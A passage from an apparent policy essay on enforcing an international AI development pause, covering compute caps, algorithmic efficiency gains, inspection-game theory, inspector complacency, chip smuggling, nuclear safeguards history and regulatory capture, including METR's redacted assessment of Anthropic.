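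Better data is even harder to control this way. In experiments that any well-funded university could run, Patel and Han found that improvements in data raised efficiency 12-fold between 2019 and 2025, while improvements in models raised it 3.7-fold. They suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, so these results may overstate the problem at the frontier.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that how much a cap would slow future research depends on whether researchers can make up for fewer experiments with better ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes that they mostly can't, though it acknowledges that this is contestable. In its model, halving the growth of computation also halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. The evidence so far suggests that a cap would slow progress without stopping it,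 which is why the MIRI draft also restricts research.

### Must the surveillance keep widening?

Matthew Barnett (not MIRI's Peter Barnett) argued in 2023 against pausing AI indefinitely. The price of computing had halved roughly every two to three years since 1945, so even a ban that made chips ten times more expensive might delay AI development by only a decade. Better algorithms would further lower the cost of developing AI, and many of them come from small experiments and published papers.

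The cost might also fall much further. On one estimate, the human brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a machine that learned as efficiently as a person would need only about 10²⁴ FLOP to reach adult ability. That much computation cost around $1 million in 2023, and 16 H100s could do it in two years. Such efficiency is possible, since the brain achieves it, but people may never find out how to match it.

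Matthew Barnett argued that as training got cheaper, the regime would have to watch ever smaller organisations and eventually individuals. It would also have to police research that most countries treat as free speech. Countries would have a strong incentive to cheat, because advanced AI could make them extremely rich. He concluded that a pause of more than a few decades would either fail or require something like a global police state, though he admitted this was uncertain.

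The premise about hardware prices is the easiest to answer. Chips get cheaper because manufacturers keep developing better ones. Governments could restrict that work because only a few factories make advanced AI chips. Peter Barnett considers new production much easier to track than chips already sold, and notes that new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. But the existing stock is growing quickly, and Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. Ansari warns that chips that meter their own use could take up to four years to develop and another four to spread widely, by which time production may be less concentrated. Controlling hardware prices would also not change the waiting times in the table, because they assume a fixed cluster of 16 H100s.

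Research restrictions address the more serious premise, but they are also a form of the policing that Matthew Barnett predicted. Their supporters hope to keep them narrow by having officials track only researchers who work on general AI capabilities. Peter Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would need some research restrictions, and he expects them to be hard to enforce. Researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and a government that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres would probably keep them out of its classified research too.

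Narrow policing is more realistic if only a few people can do the dangerous work. Peter Barnett believes that fairly few people can meaningfully advance the frontier, so a government that recruited many of them for a secret project would risk being noticed. AI that can do research would remove this advantage, because a government could copy a program instead of recruiting scientists whose absence might be noticed. There are early signs that AI is speeding up programming, but not yet that it is replacing researchers. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, the share of working days on which contributors to OpenAI's Codex software added very-high-effort code rose from about 2 percent to 8 percent in the year to mid-2026.

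Ideas may also get harder to find. One model measures the returns to research by how much efficiency improves when the total research effort ever spent on AI doubles. Returns are 1 if efficiency also doubles, and 3 if it improves eightfold. The estimates that Epoch AI collected lie on both sides of 1 and are very uncertain. In this model, a ban that stopped research effort from growing would be enough to make progress slow down. If ten years of research under the ban added as much effort as the field had spent before it, the 500-fold gain in the cluster calculation would take about 70 years at returns of 3 and about 5,000 years at returns of 1.

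This is the best reply to Matthew Barnett, because it challenges the assumption that efficiency keeps improving at a constant rate. It has two weaknesses. AI systems that do research could increase the total research effort without any more people. The model also assumes smooth progress, but Gundlach and colleagues found long periods of small refinements interrupted by rare changes of design. One discovery as important as the Transformer could therefore use up decades of the regime's margin.

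If progress continued at a constant rate, regulators would have to lower the size limit on unmonitored clusters at the same rate to keep a given ability out of reach. If progress were threefold a year, the limit would have to fall below 16 H100s after 5.7 years and below a single H100 after about eight. At 1.3-fold a year, it would reach a single chip after 34 years. Matthew Barnett's argument is therefore strong against a permanent ban. It is weaker against a moratorium of 25 or 30 years, but only if governments can hold progress to about 1.3-fold a year. If they can't, the regime seems more likely to fail than to become a police state, since a government can stop enforcing a rule far more easily than it can monitor everyone who owns a powerful chip.

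## Why inspectors become less vigilant when a rule seems to work

Governments often stop enforcing a rule without deciding to. When inspectors find nothing year after year, they have less reason to look carefully, and politicians have less reason to keep funding them.

### The inspection game

Game theorists began modelling inspections in the 1960s while working on arms control, according to Avenhaus and Zamir's *Inspection Games* (1995). In the simplest version, an operator decides whether to break a rule and an inspector decides whether to look, each without knowing the other's choice. An operator who breaks the rule gains b if the inspector doesn't look and loses F if the inspector does. The inspector loses c by inspecting and L if a violation goes undetected.

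Neither side can settle into a fixed habit. If the inspector always looks, the operator obeys and the inspections are wasted, but if the inspector never looks, the operator cheats and inspecting becomes worthwhile. In the only equilibrium, both act unpredictably, at rates that leave the other side nothing to gain by changing. When the inspector looks at a share q of cases, cheating earns (1 − q)b − qF on average. Obeying earns zero, so the two are equal when q = b/(b + F). When operators cheat in a share v of cases, the expected loss from skipping an inspection is vL, which equals the cost of inspecting when v = c/L.

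If b = 1, F = 9, c = 1 and L = 100, the inspector looks at 10 percent of cases and operators cheat in 1 percent. If a legislature then raises the penalty F to 19, inspections fall to 5 percent and violations stay at 1 percent. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, used this result to argue that heavier penalties don't reduce crime in the long run, because they deter people at first, but the police then notice less crime and ease off until breaking the law is as worthwhile as it was before.

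| Case | Inspection rate | Violation rate | Undetected violations | Inspector's average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = 9 | 10% | 1% | 0.90% | 1 |
| F = 19 | 5% | 1% | 0.95% | 1 |
| F = 9, inspections half as expensive | 10% | 0.5% | 0.45% | 0.5 |
| F = 9, inspector commits in advance | just over 10% | 0 | 0 | about 0.1 |

The heavier penalty even lets slightly more violations go undetected, because inspectors carry out fewer inspections. On this logic, the 20-year prison sentences in the Sanders–Casar bill would eventually lead to fewer inspections without making AI developers more compliant. Tsebelis applied the same reasoning to regulated industries and concluded that anyone who wants fewer violations should change the monitoring agency's payoffs, for instance by making inspections cheaper or failures more damaging to the agency.

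For AI, the relevant L is the inspector's own loss from missing a violation. A secret training run might do society enormous harm, but the official who missed it would risk a reprimand or dismissal. After twenty years without incident, that official may also come to think a missed violation wouldn't matter much. As the perceived L falls, the equilibrium violation rate rises.

### How far to trust the result

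The simple game assumes that an inspection always finds a violation if there is one. If inspections catch only half of violations, both rates double, to 20 percent and 2 percent in the first case. The game also assumes that each side knows the other's payoffs, that choices are all-or-nothing, and that the inspector can't commit to a policy in advance.

In 1992, Jack Hirshleifer and Eric Rasmusen challenged the last two assumptions. *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices* (Franckx, 2002) reviews the dispute. They found that penalties do deter if the police announce an inspection rate and stick to it. In the last row of the table, an inspector who commits to checking slightly more than 10 percent of cases removes any reason to cheat, at a tenth of the usual cost. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen also found that penalties matter when people choose how much to offend and police choose how hard to look,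 instead of each making a yes-or-no choice. Franckx kept the choices discrete and reached a middle position, in which small changes to a fine don't affect the violation rate but large ones can.

The commitment argument is right in theory, but it requires an agency to keep inspecting even when it finds no violations. The inspections then look like a waste of money, because a budget committee can see how much it would save by cancelling them but not the violations that inspections prevent.

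*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) describes an experiment in which 196 people played the game. Some could steal money from one another, and others could pay to inspect them. With the payoffs used, the theory predicted that heavier punishment would cut inspections from 83 to 20 percent and leave theft at 50 percent. In the experiment, both fell, and theft fell more than inspections did. Rauhut and Junker think punishment works because people don't reason as strategically as the theory requires.

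Other versions of the game give different answers. *Does Punishment Matter?*, which rebuilt the game using mainly British research, found that harsher punishment may reduce offending, though less reliably than rewards for obeying the law. *Risk aversion and the punishment paradox in a crime game* (Amir, Bose and colleagues, 2025) presents a model in which harsher punishment increases crime. Tsebelis's claim about penalties therefore seems to depend on how the game is set up. The claim about inspectors matters more for a long-lived regime, and it held up in the laboratory, where inspectors did less when heavier punishment kept more people honest.

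A small inspectorate may also stop inspecting altogether when violations are rare. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) simulates citizens and inspectors who copy whichever of their peers are doing better. High penalties usually eliminated crime. But when there were very few inspectors and crime started out rare, everyone eventually became a criminal, whatever the penalty. The likely reason is that inspecting is unprofitable when crime is rare, so a handful of inspectors all give it up before crime grows, leaving no active inspector to copy. An AI inspectorate would also start with few staff and few violations. But the model leaves out managers, who in a real agency can order inspectors back to work.

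### Rare violations and false alarms

Monitored data centres would produce far more records than people could read, so software would have to pick out the suspicious ones. Suppose 1 case in 100,000 is a real violation, and the software catches 99 percent of violations and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of innocent cases. For every 100,000 cases, it will almost certainly flag the one violation, along with about 100 innocent cases, so each alarm has about a 1 percent chance of being real.

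With the costs used in the inspection game, an alarm is worth following up only if it has more than a 1 percent chance of being real (c/L). Here the chance is 0.98 percent, so an inspector who weighed the costs correctly would ignore every alarm. Most people wouldn't do this calculation, but they would learn something similar from chasing a hundred false alarms in a row. If the staff investigate one alarm in ten, the system catches about 10 percent of violations, even though its software still flags 99 percent.

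If a second, equally accurate test made mistakes unrelated to those of the first, running it on the flagged cases would raise the chance that an alarm is real to about 91 percent. In practice the mistakes would often be related, because an unusual but legal computing job could trigger both tests.

People also get worse at spotting things they rarely find. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported in 2005 that volunteers searching cluttered images for tools missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. An AI system that reviewed the alarms wouldn't get bored, and it would reduce c by making each follow-up cheaper. But people would still set its sensitivity, and they would hear complaints about false alarms far more often than about missed violations.

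### How warning signs become normal

Inspectors can also become less careful without ignoring anything. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds into its flight in January 1986, killing all seven crew members. The rubber rings sealing a joint in a booster rocket had failed in the cold and let hot gas escape.

Engineers had first found damage to these rings in 1981, after the shuttle's second flight. The design allowed for no damage, so they investigated. They calculated that a ring could lose more rubber than this one had and still seal the joint, and they accepted the risk. Later flights came back with more damage, and each safe return seemed to confirm the calculation. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to treat a departure from the standard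 as acceptable because nothing bad has followed. She found that the managers had largely followed NASA's rules, so stricter obedience to procedure might not have saved the crew.

According to the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, all four earlier flights with a joint temperature of 63°F or below had O-ring damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. On the eve of the launch, engineers and managers mainly compared the flights with damage, among which the effect of temperature was hard to see.

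AI inspectors could become less vigilant in the same way. Under the MIRI draft, they could leave only about 0.3 percent of chip time unexplained at a facility with 10,000 H100s. Suppose faulty meters leave 0.5 percent unexplained one year, and an investigation finds no violation. A gap of 1 percent might then look tolerable the next year, but it would equal 88 hours of the whole facility's use, enough for three forbidden training runs.

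Vaughan's concept explains disasters better than it predicts them. Every complicated organisation accepts anomalies, and most turn out to be harmless. NASA could never have flown the shuttle if it had grounded the fleet for every anomaly.

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen offered a more general account in 1997. He argued that an organisation works within three limits: it fails financially if it costs too much to run, its staff can't cope if the workload is too heavy, and accidents happen if it gets too careless. Managers try to cut costs and workers try to save effort, which together move the organisation closer to having accidents. People try small shortcuts and keep the ones that cause no trouble.

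Extra layers of protection can hide how close that limit is, because skipping one check has no visible effect while the others hold. One of Rasmussen's examples was the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Those responsible for the ship, the harbour, the cargo and the timetable had each made decisions that seemed reasonable from their own position. An AI monitoring regime with chip registers, power meters, cameras and resident inspectors would have the same weakness, since the people in charge of each could assume the other three would catch a mistake.

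Cost pressure doesn't always make an industry less safe. Commercial aviation has become much safer over the decades even though airlines compete fiercely on price. But airlines learn from thousands of minor incidents every year, and an AI inspectorate might see very few real violations to learn from.

### Who checks the inspectors?

If inspectors become less vigilant, somebody has to inspect them, and somebody else has to inspect that person. In *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, a Nobel lecture in economics, Hurwicz (2007) asked whether this chain has to go on forever. He thought it didn't, because some guardians are honest by conviction and powerful enough to discipline the others, and voters can remove supervisors who tolerate corruption. Guards can also watch one another in a circle, so that none goes unwatched.

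Voters would be poor judges of AI inspections, which would take place inside secure buildings and deal with technical records. Hurwicz's circle, in which guardians watch one another, is more promising because the American and Chinese inspectors in MIRI's draft would each have a reason to distrust the other's government. But the circle works only if the watching succeeds, and two inspectors who have shared an office for ten uneventful years might both stop reading the logs.

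*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) proves that in many settings a supervisor can keep a monitor honest even when nobody else sees what the monitor sees. Rahman's 2010 draft illustrates this with Ann, a restaurant owner who pays Bob to check the till against the bills every night. If Ann pays a bonus for finding a mismatch, Bob will report one without counting. If she pays the same whatever he says, he has no reason to count either. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob can't tell which answer will earn his wage unless he counts the money.

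The contract gets expensive when tests are rare. If checking costs the monitor 1 unit, and 1 case in 100 contains a planted discrepancy, checking is just worthwhile when the contract pays about 1.01 units for a correct all-clear and 100 for finding the plant. The scheme also fails if the people under inspection tell the monitor which discrepancies are planted. This could happen with AI chips, because the operator might have to help set up the test.

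Rahman also explains how to avoid needing an endless chain of monitors, each checking the one before. If a lazy monitor has a shortcut that no test could reveal, the shortcut must produce the same reports as real checking, whatever the workers do, so it must also catch the same violations. Rahman showed that, under reasonable assumptions, the supervisor can always find a way of monitoring in which any deviation that would profit the monitor can be detected.

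The theory still depends on someone who keeps running the tests and acts on the results. American airport security was using covert tests by 2004, yet in 2015 undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security got fake weapons and explosives past its screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

### Tax audits and smuggled chips

Few agencies publish inspection rates over several decades, but the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does. It audited 1.67 percent of individual tax returns in 1996, 0.49 percent in 2000 and 1.11 percent in 2010. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later calculated the rate by the year in which people earned the income. It found a fall from 0.9 percent for 2010 to 0.25 percent for 2019, though the IRS still had time to open more audits for the latest years.

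Success doesn't explain these declines. The drop in the late 1990s coincided with Senate hearings on alleged abuses by tax collectors and a law requiring the IRS to focus more on customer service. IRS officials blamed the later drop mainly on lost funding and staff. Taxpayers hadn't become noticeably more honest. The IRS estimates that the share of taxes paid voluntarily and on time has stayed between about 82 and 85 percent since 2001.

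Taxpayers didn't become noticeably less honest either, which is encouraging for a regime that expects to carry out fewer inspections over time. Most people can't easily hide their wages, because employers report them to the government and withhold the tax. The IRS estimates that people misreport about 1 percent of such income, compared with 55 percent of income that nobody else reports. Records from chipmakers, cloud companies and electricity suppliers might serve the same purpose for AI, as long as the chips pass through companies that keep honest records.

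The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, enforces the restrictions the United States has placed on sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. At $30,000 a chip, 140,000 chips would be worth about $4 billion. BIS had a 2025 budget of $191 million for all export controls, and a single export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia.

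Enforcement has since become more visible. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four federal cases since 2025 in which smugglers used shell companies and false paperwork to move chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars. In October 2026, police arrested the owner of a Californian technology company on charges of smuggling servers worth over $300 million (Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). A month later, BIS began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion. The same rule covers data centres that rent significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

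This looks like the part of the inspection game's cycle in which enforcers work harder once violations become obvious. More prosecutions don't show whether smuggling is rising or falling, because they also depend on how hard prosecutors look. Officials sometimes disagree about whether a gap in the rules existed. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that for 18 months Chinese-owned firms abroad may have been able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a licence. BIS confirmed in May that such sales need one, but Trump administration officials disputed that there had been a loophole.

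Restoring enforcement later may not undo the damage. Peter Barnett points out that smuggled chips often lack the formal records that investigators would use to trace them. If 140,000 chips as fast as H100s ended up in one hidden facility, they could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about two hours.

### Could governments repair a failure?

Nuclear inspectors recovered from their failure in Iraq. During the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency had the legal right to ask for special inspections beyond the declared sites, but it didn't use that right in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider access. They found that Iraq had been enriching uranium with calutrons, large electromagnetic machines that most experts considered obsolete. They also learned that the war had interrupted a crash effort, begun after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990,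 to make a single bomb from reactor fuel that the agency was regularly inspecting.

The agency soon became more suspicious. In 1992 its chemists found that samples of North Korean plutonium didn't match the country's account of how it had made the material. When the agency asked for a special inspection, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1997 the agency's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors ask about everything from uranium mines to the manufacture of enrichment equipment. They can also visit undeclared locations, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take samples to look for traces of nuclear material. About 140 states now have such a protocol in force.

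The protocol only partly fixed the problem. States can decline it, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, fourteen years after inspectors found the discrepancy.

An AI regime would have less time to respond. Governments took six years after the discoveries in Iraq to write the protocol, and many took several more to ratify it. If efficiency improved threefold a year, then after six years 16 unmonitored H100s could train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. If governments held progress to 1.3-fold a year, the compute needed would fall only about fivefold over the same period.

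What the violator had already built would matter even more. In Iraq, inspectors could destroy the calutrons and ship the weapons-usable uranium out of the country, and they had removed the last of it by 1994. Iraqi scientists kept their knowledge, but they couldn't make a bomb without the material. A hidden AI cluster would be similar if inspectors found it before it finished training a model. Once training was finished, inspectors could never be sure they had removed every copy. They would have to watch for anyone running one. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty ways of governing models in use and found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

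## How the regulated industry gains influence over its regulator

Inspectors can become careless on their own, but the companies they inspect often have reasons to encourage carelessness, as well as money, expertise and jobs to offer. Social scientists call it capture when a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public.

### Three accounts of capture

In 1955 the political scientist Marver Bernstein argued that regulatory agencies have a life cycle. Public anger about an abuse builds for years, until legislators create an agency to stop it. The young agency is eager but inexperienced, and it faces well-organised companies just as the public decides the problem is solved. In middle age it avoids fights and starts to see the industry's health as its responsibility. In old age it mainly defends existing arrangements, until a scandal starts the cycle again. If Bernstein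 was right, an AI regime would do its best work in its first few years. The pattern isn't universal, since the US nuclear regulator grew stricter with age.

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it works mainly for their benefit. Companies want subsidies, fixed prices and barriers against new competitors, while politicians want votes and campaign money. An agency may therefore serve the industry from its first day rather than decline into doing so, and the exchange can continue for as long as it suits both sides. Stigler's evidence included American limits on truck weights in the 1930s, which were looser in states where farmers owned many trucks.

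Later research put more weight on information, careers and shared outlook. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), by Carvão, Adler and colleagues, points out that capture need not involve corruption, because companies can also use their expertise and their influence over what officials discuss. In one group of models that the economist Ernesto Dal Bó reviewed in 2006, an official learns something that a company wants to hide, and the company rewards the official for keeping quiet.

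The effect of career incentives is less certain. Officials who hope for an industry job might go easy on future employers, or they might enforce strictly to show their skill. American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, but government securities lawyers who left to defend companies had tended to be the more aggressive enforcers. Officials can also adopt an industry's outlook just by spending time with people they admire, which the law professor James Kwak calls cultural capture. All of these influences depend on how far the industry exceeds the agency in knowledge, pay and prestige, not on the agency's age, and in AI the gap is very wide.

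### Large stakes for a few, small stakes for many

Suppose that relaxing a rule would gain each of five AI companies $200 million a year and cost 300 million people $2 billion a year. The public would lose twice what the companies gained, but each person would lose an average of only $6.67. If a $10 million lobbying campaign raised the chance of relaxing the rule by 10 percentage points, one company could expect to gain $20 million in the first year, so it would profit even if it funded the campaign alone. For a citizen, an hour spent writing to a legislator would probably be worth more than $6.67, even if the letter were certain to succeed. The economist Mancur Olson explained this imbalance in 1965.

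For a catastrophic risk, the personal stakes could be far higher. If relaxing the rule raised everyone's chance of dying by 1 in 10,000, and each of 300 million people valued avoiding that at $1,000, the public would lose $300 billion. A letter with a 1 in 100 million chance of changing the outcome would be worth a thousandth of a cent to a self-interested writer, but $3,000 to someone who counted everybody's losses. This may be why small groups of committed people campaign about AI.

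### How to prove capture

In their 2013 edited book *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss complained that people diagnose capture far too freely. Critics often notice that a rule suits an industry and infer that the industry has captured the regulator, but the rule might instead reflect a small budget, bad advice or what voters wanted.

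Carpenter and Moss's test for capture has three steps. The accuser must state what the public interest requires in a form that others can dispute, show that policy moved away from it and toward what the industry wanted, and show that the industry intended the shift and did enough to plausibly have caused it. Carpenter and Moss call capture strong if the public would be better off with no regulation at all. They call it weak if regulation still helps but less than it should, in which case abolishing the agency would make matters worse.

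Capture can make rules stricter or weaker. The industries Stigler described wanted strict rules that kept competitors out, whereas in what Carpenter calls corrosive capture, companies weaken the rules that cost them money. Corrosive capture is the greater danger to a regime meant to prevent a catastrophe.

### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every aircraft design itself, so manufacturers' employees do much of this work for it. The FAA used to appoint these employees directly, but under a system it adopted in 2005 and extended to Boeing in 2009, Boeing selected and managed them. About 45 FAA staff oversaw a Boeing unit of about 1,500 people. Early in the certification of the 737 MAX, the FAA left 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016 it had handed over 79 of 91, according to the Transportation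 Department's inspector general.

The new aircraft had software called MCAS that could push its nose down in response to a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and 346 people died in the two crashes. After an 18-month investigation, the House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that Boeing had concealed crucial information from the FAA. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Some Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. It also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents who acted for the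 FAA said they had felt undue pressure.

This evidence nearly passes Carpenter and Moss's test, because the committee documented both what Boeing did and what it gained. However, an expert panel appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that delegation was an appropriate and effective system. Ignorance also caused some of the failure. The FAA did not fully understand MCAS, partly because Boeing had made it much more powerful late in development. An AI inspectorate that let developers choose what to explain could fail in the same way, even if its staff did not want to please them.

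### Offshore drilling before Deepwater Horizon

From 1982, the Minerals Management Service leased areas of seabed to oil companies, collected royalties from them and regulated their safety. In April 2010 a well blew out under the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers and causing an enormous oil spill. The national commission on the accident reported in January 2011 that the agency's pursuit of revenue had overshadowed its safety work, and that its staff lacked the training and resources to keep up with deepwater drilling. The crew had misread a crucial pressure test, and no federal rule required the test or specified how to do it. Since the early 1990s the agency had considered making companies adopt safety management plans, but the industry resisted and the plans stayed voluntary until after the accident. An Interior Department review found 55 inspectors for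 about 3,000 facilities in the Gulf, compared with 10 for 23 facilities off the Pacific coast.

The department's inspector general reported in 2008 that about a third of the staff in one of the agency's royalty programmes had taken gifts from oil companies. A 2010 report on a Louisiana office described an inspector who examined four of a company's platforms, and found nothing wrong, while negotiating for a job with that company.

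In Carpenter and Moss's own book, Christopher Carrigan disputes the seemingly obvious reading of this case as capture. Presidents and Congresses of both parties had wanted more oil and more revenue, and the agency gave them what they asked for. The worst gift-taking was in the royalty programme, which didn't inspect rigs. If Carrigan is right, stricter ethics rules would have achieved little while the agency still had to both promote and police drilling.

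The US government's centre for testing AI, CAISI, may face a similar conflict if it were required to collect safety reports. According to *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), the government refocused the centre on standards and innovation in 2025.

### A regulator that kept its independence

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had the power to keep new drugs off the market since 1938, and has faced rich companies throughout. *Reputation and Power* (Carpenter, 2010) argues that the agency's reputation protected it. In 1960 a new reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence, despite repeated pressure from the manufacturer. The drug turned out to have caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Kelsey became a national hero, and in 1962 Congress gave the agency the power to demand proof that drugs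 work.

Drug companies could complain about the FDA, but they also benefited from its reputation, because doctors trusted the drugs it approved. Its officials also had a reason to be careful, because approving a harmful drug would attract far more attention than delaying a good one.

The FDA hasn't escaped industry influence entirely. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that fund much of its review work, and in return the agency has accepted review deadlines. Carpenter and two colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed the analysis.

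An AI regulator would struggle to build the same reputation. Americans could see what thalidomide had done in countries that allowed it, so they knew what Kelsey had prevented. If an AI agency stopped a training run that would have ended in catastrophe, the public would have no similar evidence of what the agency had prevented.

### Who holds the evidence about AI?

AI developers know far more about their systems than any outsider. METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, tried to narrow this gap at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff examined internal data for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, held about 15 interviews and took no payment. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified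 tasks, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, which a regulator would need to decide how quickly to lower a compute threshold.

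Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the information could help other developers go faster. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The defence has some merit, since publishing better training methods would also make any compute limit go out of date sooner. An inspectorate with legal powers could read such material in secret, but the public would then have to trust its account of what the material meant.

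The public version of Anthropic's August risk report was more reassuring than the private one. It put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

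METR also depends on the companies' goodwill. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion on it, and it offered a job to one member of the team, who declined. Bot Mutiny adds that METR acknowledged that its criticism of redactions could affect its future access to companies. Earlier in the year, METR had assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* discloses that any of the four could have withdrawn without the public finding out, and that METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. The report also left out some unflattering claims that METR considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

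*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its employees have close social ties to people at the laboratories, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic's chief executive compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors governments place inside banks, but a bank can't ask its supervisors to leave. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. But an evaluator can hardly be operationally independent while the company controls its access.

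None of this proves capture, because nobody has shown that dependence changed METR's findings. METR kept control of its conclusions, and in May it said publicly that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion (METR 2026). A government inspectorate would have powers that METR lacks, but it would still need developers to explain their systems.

### Careers and campaign money

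The people who understand these systems best mostly work for the companies that build them. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, became head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024, and its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, joined Anthropic in 2025. Michael Kratsios went from the White House to the data company Scale AI and back to the White House. Recruiting from the industry gave the government expertise it could hardly have found elsewhere. But most federal salaries are capped just below $200,000, and a leading laboratory can pay several times that, which gives officials who want to leave a strong reason to join one.

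AI companies also spend directly on politics. In 2025 Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. Leading the Future, a campaign group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million that year to support candidates who favour light regulation. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who had sponsored an AI safety law in the New York legislature. Peter Barnett expects AI companies to grow richer and to use their own systems to influence the public. He cites a company that apparently funded an AI-generated news site devoted to discrediting critics.

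Much of the industry's persuasion appeals to national security. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025) argues that companies and officials both use the race with China to justify weaker oversight, even though technical leads are short-lived. It cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. But officials may sincerely fear China regardless of what companies tell them. This makes capture especially hard to prove in AI, because people who disagree about whether a slowdown is safe will also disagree about what the public interest requires.

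### Licences that protect incumbents

A licence application that costs $20 million in testing and legal work would take 0.2 percent of a $10 billion budget but 20 percent of a $100 million one. Critics therefore suspected self-interest when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate in 2023 for an agency to license powerful models. By 2025 Altman was telling senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous, although Stigler's theory would predict that the leading companies would keep asking for licensing. Those companies may now have more to lose from delayed releases than from new competitors.

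A licensing agency might even welcome a concentrated industry, because a few companies are easier to inspect than hundreds. But a few companies can also organise more easily. In the earlier example, a company with $200 million at stake breaks even on a $10 million campaign if the campaign raises the chance of success by 5 percentage points. A monopolist with the whole $1 billion at stake needs an increase of only 1 point.

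An international halt would also protect incumbents from newcomers with better models. The version Peter Barnett analyses lets companies keep running existing models, so the owners of the best ones would keep their lead. They might defend the halt for that reason, while lobbying for exceptions that only they could use.

### Can rivals keep one another honest?

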